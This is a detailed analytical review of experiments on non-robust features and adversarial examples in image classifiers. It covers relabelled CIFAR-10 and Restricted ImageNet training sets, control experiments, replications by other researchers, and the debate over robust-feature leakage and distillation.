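The 58.1% in the table is the share of Restricted ImageNet's test photographs that come from dog classes. ImageNet has 50 test photographs for each of its narrow classes. For example, *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?* (2022), which sorts ImageNet classes into broad groups in a similar way, lists 5,800 test images for a group of 116 classes. At that rate, the 203 classes of Restricted ImageNet have 10,150 test photographs, of which 5,900 come from the 118 dog classes.

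This assumes that nobody balanced the nine groups, and there is no sign that anybody did. Tsipras and colleagues, who used the data set before the 2019 experiments, write only that they train and evaluate on the images in these classes. The robustness library selects the groups from an ordinary copy of ImageNet by ranges of class numbers, and its documentation mentions no balancing step. If the groups were balanced, a classifier that always gave the same answer would score 11.1%.

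The random-target score of 87.9% is well above even the higher baseline. It corresponds to about 8,920 correct answers. At most 5,900 of those were dogs, so the new classifier must have got at least 71% of the other animals right (about 3,020 of 4,250).

This score is also closer to that of ordinary training, with a gap of 9 points compared with 32 on CIFAR-10. Restricted ImageNet has roughly 250,000 training photographs, five times as many as CIFAR-10, and they are much larger. Either difference could make the perturbations easier to learn from, but the two data sets differ in too many other ways to identify the cause from this comparison.

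The deterministic-target score of 64.4% is only six points above the baseline. A classifier that recognised every dog could reach that score by getting just 15% of the other animals right.

Still, it would be odd for a classifier trained on this set to label most photographs "dog". Every training photograph of a dog is labelled "cat", and the only images labelled "dog" show insects and make up about a tenth of the set. Always predicting "cat", the most common training label, would be correct for only 2.5% of the test photographs. A network that relied on the visible animals would also label the dogs "cat". To score 64.4%, the new classifier had to label at least 39% of the dogs "dog", even if it classified every other animal correctly.

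The score could still be partly an accident. Clean photographs lack the strong perturbations that were in every training image, and without them a network might put most pictures in the same class. If that class were "dog", the overall accuracy would look respectable. Accuracies for each of the nine groups would settle this, but the paper reports only the totals. CIFAR-10 is therefore the better evidence for deterministic targets, and it is also the data set for which Ilyas and colleagues report control experiments.

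### Perturbations from a robust classifier

For one control, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt both CIFAR-10 sets with a robust classifier as the first classifier. They had trained it adversarially with a budget of 0.5, the same budget as in the main CIFAR-10 experiment. A robust classifier resists small changes, so PGD has trouble finding a permitted perturbation that makes it predict the target class. The new classifiers then had much less to learn from the perturbations:

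| First classifier | Random targets, correct test labels | Deterministic targets, correct test labels | Deterministic targets, shifted test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.3% | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Robust | 25.2% | 5.8% | 65.5% |

With perturbations made using the robust classifier, the random-target score fell by 38 points to 25.2%, and the deterministic-target score fell to 5.8%, which is below chance, as one would expect from a network that relies on the visible objects. These drops rule out explanations in which the source of the perturbations doesn't matter. If a programming error had let some correct labels into the training data, or if networks could learn real classes from any mislabelled photographs with a little computed noise, the sets made with the robust classifier should have worked about as well as the others.

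The random-target score of 25.2% is still well above 10%. One possible reason is robust feature leakage. Another is that robust classifiers are only partly robust. Ilyas and colleagues found that an attack with the same budget that could aim for any wrong class lowered such a classifier's accuracy by about 20 points. Their explanation for the low scores, that the robust classifier's prediction will not change under the attack, is therefore only roughly true. Reaching one particular target is harder, but PGD probably succeeded on some images, so the control weakens the signal in the perturbations without removing it.

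Ilyas and colleagues plotted accuracy on the training set and on the clean test set over nearly 200 passes through each of the four relabelled sets. When the robust classifier had supplied the perturbations, accuracy on clean images declined as training went on. The figures of 25.2% and 5.8% come from the end of training, so the same networks had done better earlier. The contrast with the results from the standard first classifier might be smaller if each network were measured at its highest accuracy.

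The paper doesn't explain the decline. With random targets, memorisation is a plausible cause. A network may first learn the weak patterns that many images with the same label share, then lower its training loss further by memorising individual images, which doesn't help on new ones. With deterministic targets, the visible objects predict every label, so the network doesn't need to memorise. Its clean accuracy may fall because it gets better at using those objects to predict labels.

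### Scores on shifted labels

The last column of the table shows how much the classifiers trained with deterministic targets learned from the visible objects. The network trained on perturbations from the standard classifier matched the correct label far more often than the shifted one, but the network trained on perturbations from the robust classifier matched the shifted label more often, on 65.5% of the test images.

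This reversal shows that the visible objects were not too hard to learn. Both training sets contain the same photographs with the same wrong labels, and only the faint perturbations differ. A network can evidently learn from these photographs to label dogs as "frogs", yet the network trained on the standard classifier's perturbations matched the shifted labels on only 16.2% of the test images.

Without any perturbations, the deterministic rule would only rename the classes. Training on dogs labelled "frog" would be no harder than training on dogs labelled "dog", and the network should match the shifted labels about 95% of the time. With the robust classifier's perturbations, however, the figure is 30 points lower. This is further evidence that the perturbations contained some usable information about the target, or at least disturbed the learning of the visible objects.

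The network trained on the standard classifier's perturbations gave a wrong answer for 56.3% of the clean images. It chose the shifted label for 16.2% of the images and another wrong label for 40.1%. If it had spread its wrong answers evenly over the nine wrong classes, the shifted label would have received only 6.3%. The higher share suggests that the visible objects influenced some predictions. Ordinary confusions may also contribute, because the rule shifts some classes to others that look similar, such as deer to dog.

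So the network relied more on the non-robust features than on the visible ones, but it used both. How much more depends on the details of the experiment. When Nakkiran repeated the test with an $\ell_2$ attack, the scores were 33.2% on correct labels and 27.3% on shifted ones.

### Choosing the training settings

Researchers normally choose training settings by trying several and keeping the one that scores best on a validation set, a group of labelled images kept out of training. This doesn't work well here because images held out from a relabelled set have the same kind of wrong labels as the training images.

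With deterministic targets, a high validation score could mean that the network uses the perturbations, the visible objects or both. In the two-feature example, we couldn't infer accuracy on clean points even from a perfect fit to the relabelled ones. With random targets, a high validation score shows that the network uses the perturbations, since nothing else predicts the labels. But the network may have learned a quirk of the first classifier that is useless on clean images.

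Ilyas and colleagues write that they had no meaningful way to use validation to decide when to stop training, since accuracy on held-out relabelled images would not predict accuracy on the original data. They therefore report accuracy at the last iteration, not the highest accuracy reached during training. This is a sound decision, because picking the best iteration would have required the correct labels of the test images.

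The same difficulty applies to the other settings, and the paper is less clear about them. It states that they all came from a grid search, which means trying every combination from a short list of options. The options were three learning rates (0.1, 0.05 and 0.01), two batch sizes (128 and 256 images per update), whether to lower the learning rate during training, and whether to use data augmentation, which randomly changes the images during training. This gives 24 combinations for each training set, and the paper doesn't state which score was used to choose between them.

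The hyperparameter search picked different settings for each dataset. On CIFAR-10, the random-target network used a learning rate of 0.01 with data augmentation, and the deterministic-target network used 0.1 without it. On Restricted ImageNet, neither network used augmentation, and the learning rates were 0.01 for random targets and 0.05 for deterministic ones.

If accuracy on the clean test set determined the outcome of the search, the correct labels had some influence on the reported results, but they could not have created the effect. The accuracy of a classifier that guesses at random on 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so the best of 24 such classifiers would typically score below 11%.

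The more serious worry is that some learning rates may lead a network to rely on the perturbations, and others on the visible objects. A search for high clean accuracy would then select the settings most favourable to the non-robust features. The 43.7% would show that ordinary training can produce a network that relies on these features over visible objects, but not that it usually does. This worry applies less to the random-target result, because the visible objects there don't help predict the labels. Accuracies for all 24 combinations would show how much the choice mattered.

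### The check on CIFAR-10.1

Ilyas and colleagues also tested both CIFAR-10 classifiers on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of about 2,000 photographs with the same ten classes. They did this to guard against overfitting to the usual test images, which could have come from their own choice of settings or from the many earlier studies that used those images.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, built their collection of test images to resemble the original as closely as possible. They drew new pictures from Tiny Images, the database CIFAR-10 came from, and matched the mix of search keywords within each class. One researcher selected candidates, and another removed unclear pictures. They also discarded near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 images and ran no classifier on the new pictures until the collection was finished. Ordinary classifiers still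 did worse on it than on the original test set. The accuracy of ResNets, for example, fell from about 93% to about 85%.

The classifier trained on the random-target set scored 55% on CIFAR-10.1, compared with 63.3% on the original test set. An ordinary ResNet shows a similar drop. The classifier trained on the deterministic-target set scored 44%, almost the same as its 43.7% on the original test set. With 2,000 images, the sampling error is about two points either way. Both scores are far above the 10% expected from guessing, so what the networks learned clearly applies to photographs that weren't used to tune them.

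Ilyas and colleagues add that both classifiers did better than a known trend predicts. The trend is a straight line that relates accuracy on the two test sets. In a follow-up, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), the line is

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.69 \times \text{original accuracy} - 72.7\%.$$

The line fitted by Recht and colleagues predicts about 34% for the random-target classifier and 1% for the deterministic-target one. But they fitted it to classifiers with original accuracies between 83% and 98%, and it makes no sense far below that range. It predicts −56% for a classifier that guesses, which should score 10% on both test sets. Beating the line therefore doesn't show that a classifier generalises unusually well.

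The follow-up also found that the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed on the new images, even though researchers had had years of chances to overfit to the original CIFAR-10 test images. A search over 24 combinations of settings is therefore unlikely to cause much overfitting. But testing on CIFAR-10.1 can't show whether the search favoured settings that make a network rely on non-robust features, because such a network should do well on any clean photographs of the ten classes, including new ones.

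## Does the result hold with other networks, attacks and data?

Other researchers have reproduced the random-target result with their own networks, reaching 62% and 77% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, and the effect also appears on pictures of digits and clothes. The deterministic-target result is less consistent. In some versions of the experiment, the new classifier relies mostly on the visible objects. If the attacker designs the perturbations to fool only the first classifier, the new one learns almost nothing about the real classes.

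### Other architectures

Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on a deterministic-target set they had made with a ResNet-50. They wanted to study transfer, in which an adversarial example made for one network also fools another.

For each architecture, they compared the clean accuracy of a network trained on the relabelled images with how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture. Architectures that learned more from the relabelled images were also easier to fool. The pattern was the same in a stricter version that Nakkiran had suggested, where a transfer counted only if the other network chose the attacker's target class.

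This fits World 2, in which attacks transfer because networks learn the same real patterns. An architecture that relies heavily on those patterns should learn more from the relabelled set and also misclassify the attacked images more often. However, the trend comes from only five architectures, all trained on perturbations made with one ResNet-50, so it could look different with another first classifier.

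### Repetitions on CIFAR-10

Crawford and colleagues repeated both versions of the experiment in 2026, again with ResNet-50s. Their classifiers scored 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with deterministic ones, compared with 63.3% and 43.7% in 2019. The random-target scores differ by only about a point, but the deterministic-target scores differ by ten, far more than sampling error can explain. The deterministic-target score therefore probably depends on details of the attack or the training.

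Kumano and colleagues stayed closer to the original attack, with the same nominal $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 and 100 steps of 0.1. They replaced the ResNet-50 with a WideResNet, which has fewer but much wider layers, and got 77.1% with random targets and 42.8% with deterministic ones. They also drew the random targets only from the nine wrong classes, which should if anything lower the score, so the 14-point gain over the 2019 random-target result probably comes from the network or its training.

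Ilyas and colleagues used another method to make images that look mislabelled. They paired each training photograph, say of a cat, with a randomly chosen one, perhaps of a dog. Over 1,000 steps they altered the dog photograph until it produced nearly the same values as the cat photograph in the first classifier's last hidden layer, and they labelled the result "cat". A new classifier trained on these images scored 87.7% on the clean CIFAR-10 test set. Ilyas and colleagues report the same outcome when the new classifier had a different architecture from the first. Crawford and colleagues got 81.5% with their version of the method.

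These scores are much higher than those for the relabelled sets, but they are weaker evidence about small perturbations. The pseudocode for this method keeps pixel values valid but doesn't limit the size of the perturbation, although the images still look more like the dog than the cat. The method also copies a long list of internal values from a real photograph of a cat, whereas the relabelling attack only raises the score of one class.

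Mouton and colleagues extended the random-target experiment to biomedical images in 2026 and report useful non-robust features there too. Nobody seems to have published a version that uses photograph collections larger than Restricted ImageNet, or one that uses vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches and have replaced convolutional networks in many applications.

### Digits, clothes and sparse attacks

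Kumano and colleagues ran the widest set of variations. Besides CIFAR-10, they used MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains clothes, shoes and bags in the same small greyscale format. Both of these datasets have ten classes. They used a six-layer convolutional network for these simpler images.

They also compared three kinds of attack. Two were PGD attacks, one with a limit on the $\ell_2$ norm and the other with a limit on the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The third limited the $L_0$ norm, which is the number of pixels changed, regardless of how much each one changes. This attack starts with every pixel locked. At each step it unlocks the pixel with the largest gradient, then adjusts all the unlocked pixels. It could change up to 10 pixels of an MNIST image, 35 of a Fashion-MNIST image and 150 of a CIFAR-10 image.

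The table gives accuracy on clean test images with correct labels. Guessing would score about 10% on all three data sets.

| Attack and targets | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$, random | 28.4% | 10.5% | 54.9% |
| $L_0$, deterministic | 0.71% | 1.31% | 16.8% |
| $\ell_2$, random | 92.9% | 54.8% | 77.1% |
| $\ell_2$, deterministic | 38.4% | 25.1% | 42.8% |
| $\ell_\infty$, random | 89.1% | 61.4% | 77.2% |
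| $\ell_\infty$, deterministic | 10.3% | 22.9% | 51.5% |

With random targets, networks trained on images from the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks scored far above chance on every data set. The MNIST network reached 92.9% even though a person would have labelled every one of its training images differently.

Some of these perturbations were much larger than those of 2019. The $\ell_\infty$ budget for CIFAR-10 was 0.1, which is 26 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, or 13 if they run from −1 to 1, as they do in the noise images that Kumano and colleagues used elsewhere. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST the budget was 0.3. People could probably see changes that large, although they should still recognise the digit or the shoe. So the 2019 claim that the images look almost unchanged doesn't apply to all of these results.

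Deterministic targets gave a lower score than random ones in all nine comparisons. The lowest score was 0.71%, for the $L_0$ attack on MNIST. This is far below chance, so the network had presumably learned the shifted labels from the visible digits. Scores on the shifted labels would confirm this, but Kumano and colleagues don't report them. Without them, the 10.3% for the $\ell_\infty$ attack on MNIST is also hard to interpret. It is about chance, but it could come from a network that follows the perturbation on some images and the visible digit on most others.

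The $L_0$ results show that the useful signal can be confined to a fraction of the pixels instead of being spread faintly over the whole image. On CIFAR-10, changing at most 150 of an image's 1,024 pixels was enough for 54.9% accuracy with random targets. On Fashion-MNIST, the new classifier learned nothing useful from the same kind of attack. Kumano and colleagues suggest that changing a few pixels may not be enough to override the features of an object that fills much of the image.

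### Perturbations on random noise

Kumano and colleagues point out that a relabelled photograph may happen to contain its new class, such as a frog image labelled "horse" with horses in the background. To exclude this, they replaced the photographs with random noise. They used a classifier trained on real images to perturb each noise image toward a random target class, and gave it the target's label. They then trained a new classifier on only these noise images and tested it on photographs.

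| Attack on noise images | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | 33.2% | 26.2% | 9.87% |
| $\ell_2$ | 27.9% | 30.2% | 10.2% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 31.9% | 26.2% | 9.74% |

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the new classifiers recognised about three in ten real images, roughly three times the chance rate. The noise had no visible objects, so the classifiers must have learned from the perturbations. Kumano and colleagues also tried larger training sets, up to 1.2 million noise images. Accuracy rose with the number of images in several cases and hardly changed in others.

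On CIFAR-10 the new classifiers were no better than guessing. Kumano and colleagues suspect that noise differs too much from photographs for the network to apply what it learned. Noise worked better for Ilyas and colleagues, who applied their hidden-layer method to it with 10,000 steps per image. Their new classifier scored 45.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.7% when they used photographs. They also mention the difference between noise and real photographs as a possible reason for the gap.

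In another experiment by Kumano and colleagues, even the original images were noise. They generated 1,000 noise images with 10,000 values each, labelled them +1 or −1 at random, and trained a small network to fit the labels. They then perturbed 10,000 new noise images toward random labels, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.78, and trained a second network on the perturbed images with those labels. The second network gave 99% of the original 1,000 images the labels that the first had memorised. A network trained on noise without perturbations got about 50%.

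The 99% result came from random labels, so there were no real classes to recognise. Perturbations can evidently transmit what a network has memorised about particular images. Memorised labels alone can't explain the results on real photographs, because those test images were new to both networks.

### Perturbations that fool only one network

Nakkiran repeated the deterministic-target experiment on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 as the first classifier instead of the larger ResNet-50. The perturbation budgets were larger than in 2019, at 2.5 for an $\ell_2$ attack (five times the original) and 8/255 for an $\ell_\infty$ attack. Each attack took 10 steps instead of 100.

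With ordinary PGD and the $\ell_2$ norm, the new classifier matched the correct labels slightly more often than the shifted ones. With the $\ell_\infty$ norm, it matched the shifted labels more often, at 40.4% against 23.7% for the correct ones. So the classifier doesn't always rely more on the perturbation than on the visible object, even when the photographs and labels are the same.

The $\ell_\infty$ norm doesn't cause the reversal by itself. In the $\ell_\infty$ experiment by Kumano and colleagues, the new classifier gave the correct label for 51.5% of the test images, so it gave the shifted label for at most 48.5%. They used a larger attack budget, more attack steps and a different network, any of which could explain the different result.

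Nakkiran's main aim was to build perturbations that contain no useful patterns at all. The starting point was an intuition about how PGD works. If planes usually appear against a blue sky, an attack that pushes a dog toward "plane" may make the picture slightly bluer, and a new classifier could learn from that. To prevent this, Nakkiran trained ten more ResNet-18s from different random starting weights and changed the loss that the attack minimises:

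$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y)$$

Here $f$ is the first classifier, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$ are the additional networks, $x'$ is the perturbed image, $t$ is the target class and $y$ is the correct class. For an image of a dog with the target "frog", the first term rewards changes that make the first classifier predict "frog", and the sum rewards changes that keep the other ten predicting "dog". If a change adds something that real frogs have, those ten networks will probably respond to it too, so the attack has to find changes that affect only the first classifier.

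Nakkiran then tested the perturbed images on newly trained networks that were not used in the attack. The second and third columns of the table show how often each attack produced the target class, and the last two show what a new classifier learned from the relabelled images.

| Attack | First classifier gives target | Fresh network gives target | New classifier, correct labels | New classifier, shifted labels |
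|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, $\ell_2$ | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Ordinary PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Modified loss, $\ell_2$ | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Modified loss, $\ell_\infty$ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The modified attack almost always fooled the first classifier but hardly ever fooled a new one. Classifiers trained on these images learned to call dogs "frogs", as a person would expect from the labels. Nakkiran concludes that both kinds of perturbation described in 2019 exist. Ordinary PGD finds perturbations with useful patterns, but many others exploit only the quirks of one network.

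The low scores on correct labels may have a second cause. The added terms penalise frog patterns, but they also reward anything that makes the ten networks more confident of "dog", so the attack may strengthen faint dog patterns in images labelled "frog". A new classifier would then learn to associate those patterns with the wrong class. Nakkiran mentions an alternative that subtracts the ten networks' average gradient for the target class, which avoids directly rewarding dog patterns. This worked well for small budgets, but the loss above was easier to optimise for larger ones.

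Random targets avoid most of this problem, because any strengthened dog patterns then come with many different labels. Crawford and colleagues built both kinds of set with Nakkiran's loss. Their new classifiers scored 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with deterministic ones. The 11.3% is close to the 10% expected from guessing, which supports Nakkiran's conclusion that these perturbations contain almost nothing useful. The small excess may come from useful patterns that the attack failed to remove, as Crawford and colleagues acknowledge.

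They also found that these perturbations are fragile. They attacked test images with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255, then applied the small random changes common in training, such as flips, crops, slight rotations and colour shifts. The first classifier still gave the target class for 95.1% of the ordinary adversarial examples. For those designed not to transfer, it gave the target class for only 3.9% and the correct class for 85.7%. A new classifier that trains with such changes would therefore rarely be trained on the perturbation in a form that affects even the first classifier.

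In a reply printed with Nakkiran's comment, Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples exploit only quirks, and say they never meant to rule this out. They had claimed that useful non-robust features exist and cause at least part of the vulnerability, so fixing the quirks would not eliminate adversarial examples. They also see Nakkiran's experiment as support for their account of transfer, since networks learned nothing from perturbations that don't transfer. They say Nakkiran's result falls on the trend line from their comparison of five architectures.

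This fairly answers the claim that adversarial examples are only quirks or only features. The reply is less convincing where it repeats the argument that the 2019 classifier would have relied mostly on the visible objects if PGD added only a faint trace of useful patterns. In Nakkiran's $\ell_\infty$ experiment with ordinary PGD, the new classifier did rely mostly on the visible objects.

Nakkiran also derived a consequence for training sets with correct labels. If someone perturbs every training image toward the next class but keeps its original label, so that a dog perturbed toward "frog" is still labelled "dog", the result is the deterministic-target set with the classes renamed. A network trained on it should therefore learn the same thing under different names. By the 2019 figures, it would give clean images the label of the previous class 43.7% of the time, for example labelling dogs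 "deer". An attacker who could make tiny changes to every training image could therefore ruin a classifier without changing any labels.

### Changing how the first classifier learns

The first classifier's training affects how much another network can learn from its perturbations. Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* by measuring how abruptly a network's prediction changes. They moved in a straight line from an image to its adversarial version and recorded the probabilities of the original and adversarial classes along the way. The boundary thickness is the distance over which the original class's lead falls from 75 percentage points to zero. If the boundary is thin, the prediction switches from "dog" to "cat" within a very short distance.

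Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-56s on CIFAR-10 in four ways. The first used standard settings, including weight decay, which keeps the weights small. The second left out weight decay, the third used a much lower learning rate, and the fourth used mixup, which trains on blends of two images with blended labels. They attacked each network with random wrong targets and an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.0, then trained smaller ResNet-20s on the relabelled images.

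The thicker the first classifier's boundary, the lower the new classifier's clean accuracy. The first classifier's own accuracy doesn't explain the differences. The network without weight decay was only 91.8% accurate on clean images, compared with 94.3% for standard training, yet new classifiers trained with its perturbations had the highest clean accuracy. The result also depended on how long the first classifier had trained.

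Yang and colleagues conclude that a thick boundary removes non-robust features. That may be right, but weight decay, learning rate and mixup also change many other properties of a network. As an explanation, they conjecture that attacks on a thicker and perhaps more complex boundary produce more random perturbations, but they leave this to future work.

Adversarial training changes the first classifier more drastically. In 2019, a new classifier learned little from a robust classifier's perturbations. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, got a better result using networks saved during adversarial training, at the 60th and the 1,000th pass through the CIFAR-10 training set. They attacked the training images with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255, allowing any wrong class as the outcome. They kept only the images that the network misclassified and gave each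 the network's wrong label. The attack succeeded on 78% of the images for the earlier network and 35% for the later one, so they used equal numbers from both.

Ordinary training on these images led to more than 55% accuracy on clean test images in both cases. But Wang and colleagues continued training the saved network that had supplied the perturbations, rather than starting from random weights. This network could already recognise the ten classes.

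As a control, Wang and colleagues continued training with random labels instead, and accuracy fell to about 10%. This doesn't prove their claim that the network's earlier ability had nothing to do with the result. The wrong labels were the saved network's own predictions, so it could fit many of them with little change to its weights and keep much of its earlier ability. Fitting random labels required larger changes. Training a new classifier from random weights would have been a much better test.

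### Conditions that help and conditions that hurt

Random targets help wherever researchers have tried both rules. The size of the perturbation matters too. Crawford and colleagues compared the average output of four extra networks before and after ordinary PGD attacks on a standard ResNet-50. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 3/255, about 40% of the successful attacks changed that output by less than a tenth of the typical difference between real images of the two classes, compared with 0.2% at a budget of 8/255. Small perturbations thus often exploit quirks of a single network, while larger ones usually change patterns that other networks also use.

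They also estimated the smallest perturbation that changes such shared patterns. On CIFAR-10, its average $\ell_2$ norm was 0.38 for standard networks and 1.61 for robust ones. The 2019 budget of 0.5 lies between these values, which fits the success with a standard first classifier and the poor results with a robust one. For robust networks, the $\ell_\infty$ estimate was 0.051, or 13 brightness levels. Wang and colleagues used a larger budget of 16 levels, so their perturbations may well have contained useful patterns, though their test can't confirm it.

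The noise experiment with two classes shows the effect of perturbation size under more controlled conditions. When Kumano and colleagues raised the $\ell_2$ budget from 0.01 to 0.1 and then to 0.78, accuracy rose from 51% to 67% and then to 99%. With the largest budget, accuracy also rose with the number of perturbed noise images, from 65% for 100 images to 99% for 10,000.

A large budget is not enough to ensure a high score, though. Nakkiran's $\ell_2$ budget was five times that of the 2019 paper, but the score on correct labels was ten points lower. The two experiments also used different networks and numbers of attack steps, and no published comparison seems to vary these factors one at a time.

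Transfer predicts the experiment's success more consistently than size does. In Nakkiran's four sets, the new classifier's accuracy on correct labels rises with the share of attacks that also fool a fresh network, from 2.5% at a transfer rate of 0.8% to 33.2% at 82.5%. On CIFAR-10, the experiment is therefore most likely to succeed with real photographs, a first classifier with ordinary training, randomly drawn targets and perturbations that fool other networks. It would most likely fail with the same photographs and labels if the perturbations fooled only the first classifier.

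## Could the accuracy come from visible cues or from copying the first classifier?

Two other explanations of the 2019 accuracies give non-robust features a smaller role or none. One is that the perturbations contain faint traces of ordinary visible patterns, such as the colouring of a cat, which the new classifier learns from. Goh tested this explanation in 2019. The other, which Wallace argued for, is that the relabelled images pass on the first classifier's decisions, so the new classifier becomes a partial copy of a network trained on correct labels.

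### Measuring robust feature leakage

Robust feature leakage was enough for perfect accuracy with random targets in the two-feature example, so the question is how much it contributes on real photographs.

Goh first needed features that were provably robust, and took ten from a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10, one for each class. Each feature is a weighted sum of pixel values, $f(x) = w \cdot x$, which makes the worst attack easy to calculate. With an $\ell_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$, no perturbation can change the sum by more than $\varepsilon\|w\|$. The attacker can therefore lower the feature's average agreement with its class to

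$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] - \varepsilon\,\|w\|$$

and no further, where $y$ is +1 for images of that class and −1 for all others. Goh required this value to be at least zero for a budget of 0.25. A second requirement was that at least 80% of the linear classifier's predictions on test images should stay the same under every perturbation of that size.

Goh then trained a new linear classifier on the relabelled images, but gave it only these ten numbers for each image. On the clean test set, it scored 23.5% after training on the random-target set and 6.81% after training on the deterministic-target set.

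The 23.5% accuracy is above the 10% expected from guessing, so the random-target set does leak robust features. Goh calls this a weak lower bound because ten weighted sums of pixels capture very little of what people see in a photograph. A robust deep network could supply features that no weighted sum can represent, and a classifier that used them might score higher with the same training set.

The leakage may be smaller than it looks, because Goh certified the features for a budget of 0.25, while Ilyas and colleagues perturbed the images with a budget of 0.5. A linear feature's agreement with the correct class falls in proportion to the budget, so a feature that only just passes at 0.25 points to the wrong class at 0.5 and would count as non-robust in the actual experiment. If any of the ten features passed narrowly, some of the 23.5% may come from non-robust features.

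The bound also applies to what a classifier can learn from robust features in this set, and the ResNet-50 of 2019 may have learned something different. The two classifiers may get many of the same test images right for different reasons, so subtracting 23.5 from the ResNet-50's score doesn't give the share that depends on non-robust features.

### The right comparison

Goh writes that robust features explain 23.5% accuracy "out of 88%", but the matching CIFAR-10 score for random targets is 63.3%. The 88% fits both the random-target result on Restricted ImageNet (87.9%) and the 87.7% that Ilyas and colleagues got on CIFAR-10 with their hidden-layer method, which produces a different training set. Goh's comparison with 44% for deterministic targets is correct.

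Leakage looks more important when Goh's result is compared with the right figure. Goh's ten features score 13.5 points above the 10% expected by guessing, about a quarter of the ResNet-50's 53.3-point gain. Compared with 88%, they would achieve only about a sixth of the gain.

The 23.5% is also close to the 25.2% from the control in which the perturbations came from a robust classifier, but the two experiments restricted different things. Goh kept the standard classifier's perturbations and limited what the new classifier could use, while Ilyas and colleagues changed the source of the perturbations and trained a whole ResNet-50 without limiting what it could use.

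The control shows roughly how much accuracy leakage can produce. A robust classifier relies mostly on robust features, so an attack on it should change those features more than an attack on a standard network would. A ResNet-50 ended at 25.2% even with this presumably stronger leakage, so leakage probably doesn't account for most of the 63.3%. The estimate is rough because the control network had scored higher earlier in its training.

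### Why deterministic targets avoid the objection

With deterministic targets, the robust features point to the wrong class, so a classifier that uses only them learns to call dogs "frogs". Goh's 6.81% is about what we would expect with no leakage. If the linear classifier gave the shifted label for 35% of the clean images and spread its remaining answers evenly over the other nine classes, it would label 65/9, or about 7.2%, of the images correctly. Goh concludes that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy on this set. Engstrom and colleagues call leakage a valid concern, but say it doesn't affect their main claim, which rests on the deterministic-target result.

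The experiments with random noise don't help rule out leakage. Noise contains no visible objects, but an attack can add faint robust patterns to it, just as it can to a photograph. Kumano and colleagues write they do not consider whether the perturbations they study are robust or non-robust.

### Learning from another network's mistakes

Distillation usually means training one network to reproduce the outputs of another. Wallace argues that the relabelling experiment is an indirect form of distillation. The first classifier learned from correctly labelled photographs, and each relabelled image carries the label that this classifier assigns to it. A new classifier that fits enough of these images could partly reproduce the first one.

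To show that this doesn't require perturbations, Wallace used the 18,768 unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs mislabelled by a briefly trained ResNet-18, which had 63.1% accuracy on the test set. Wallace then trained a new ResNet-18, with random starting weights, for 50 passes on only these photographs with the wrong labels. It scored 49.7% on the clean test set.

The wrong answers are informative because a partly trained network tends to confuse things that have something in common. A cat that it calls a dog probably looks more like a dog than most cats do.

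In Wallace's next experiment, the images showed clothes and the labels were digits. A small convolutional network learned to read MNIST digits with 99.1% accuracy. Wallace ran it on the Fashion-MNIST images and saved its answers as labels, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these images and labels got 91.04% of the MNIST test digits right. The score rose to 94.5% when Wallace rescaled the clothing images with the mean and variance of the digit images.

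| Training images | Source of the labels | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs with perturbations (2019 random-target set) | Random draw before the attack | CIFAR-10 | 63.3% |
| Unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs | Mistakes of a partly trained network | CIFAR-10 | 49.7% |
| Unaltered pictures of clothes | Answers of a digit classifier | MNIST | 91.04% |
| Random noise with $\ell_2$ perturbations | Random draw before the attack | MNIST | 27.9% |

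Wallace concludes that the 2019 perturbations "are not necessary to enable learning". This is true of mislabelled images in general, but not of the 2019 random-target set. In Wallace's sets, a trained network assigned the labels from the images, so the labels contain the information. In the random-target set, only the perturbations connect the labels to the images.

Wallace also gives a small example with no real classes, using 32 random points in a square with sides of length 1, each with a random label. A small network memorised all 32 labels. Wallace then moved the points by up to 0.12 in each direction to change the network's predictions, and trained a second network on the moved points with their new predictions as labels. The second network gave 23 of the 32 original points their original labels. Guessing would do that well about one time in a hundred.

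The second network must have learned something about the first one's arbitrary boundary, since there was no real pattern to find. But copying is easy in this example because the moved points can trace much of the boundary. An attacker can move each of the 32 points within a region covering up to 6% of the square, and the areas of these regions add up to nearly twice that of the square. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, while each point here has two, so 50,000 images cover a far smaller part of the possible inputs.

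### Copying weights or copying features

If the new classifier is a copy, it could have copied the first network's weights or its features. Images can be designed to transmit weights. In dataset distillation, which Ilyas and colleagues mention, researchers compute a small set of images whose gradients push a network toward particular weights. These images don't look natural.

Engstrom and colleagues argue that the relabelled images can't work by passing on the first classifier's weights, because networks with other architectures also learn from the images. A network with different layers doesn't have weights that correspond to those of a ResNet-50, but it can still learn to respond to the same patterns in an image.

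Copied quirks would not help on clean photographs, so the remaining possibility is that the second classifier copies features from the first. Engstrom and colleagues say this is their own hypothesis. They add that ordinary training could also be called feature distillation, with the people who labelled the photographs as the teachers. Wallace's results fit this description too, because patterns learned from another network's mistakes can still help on real photographs.

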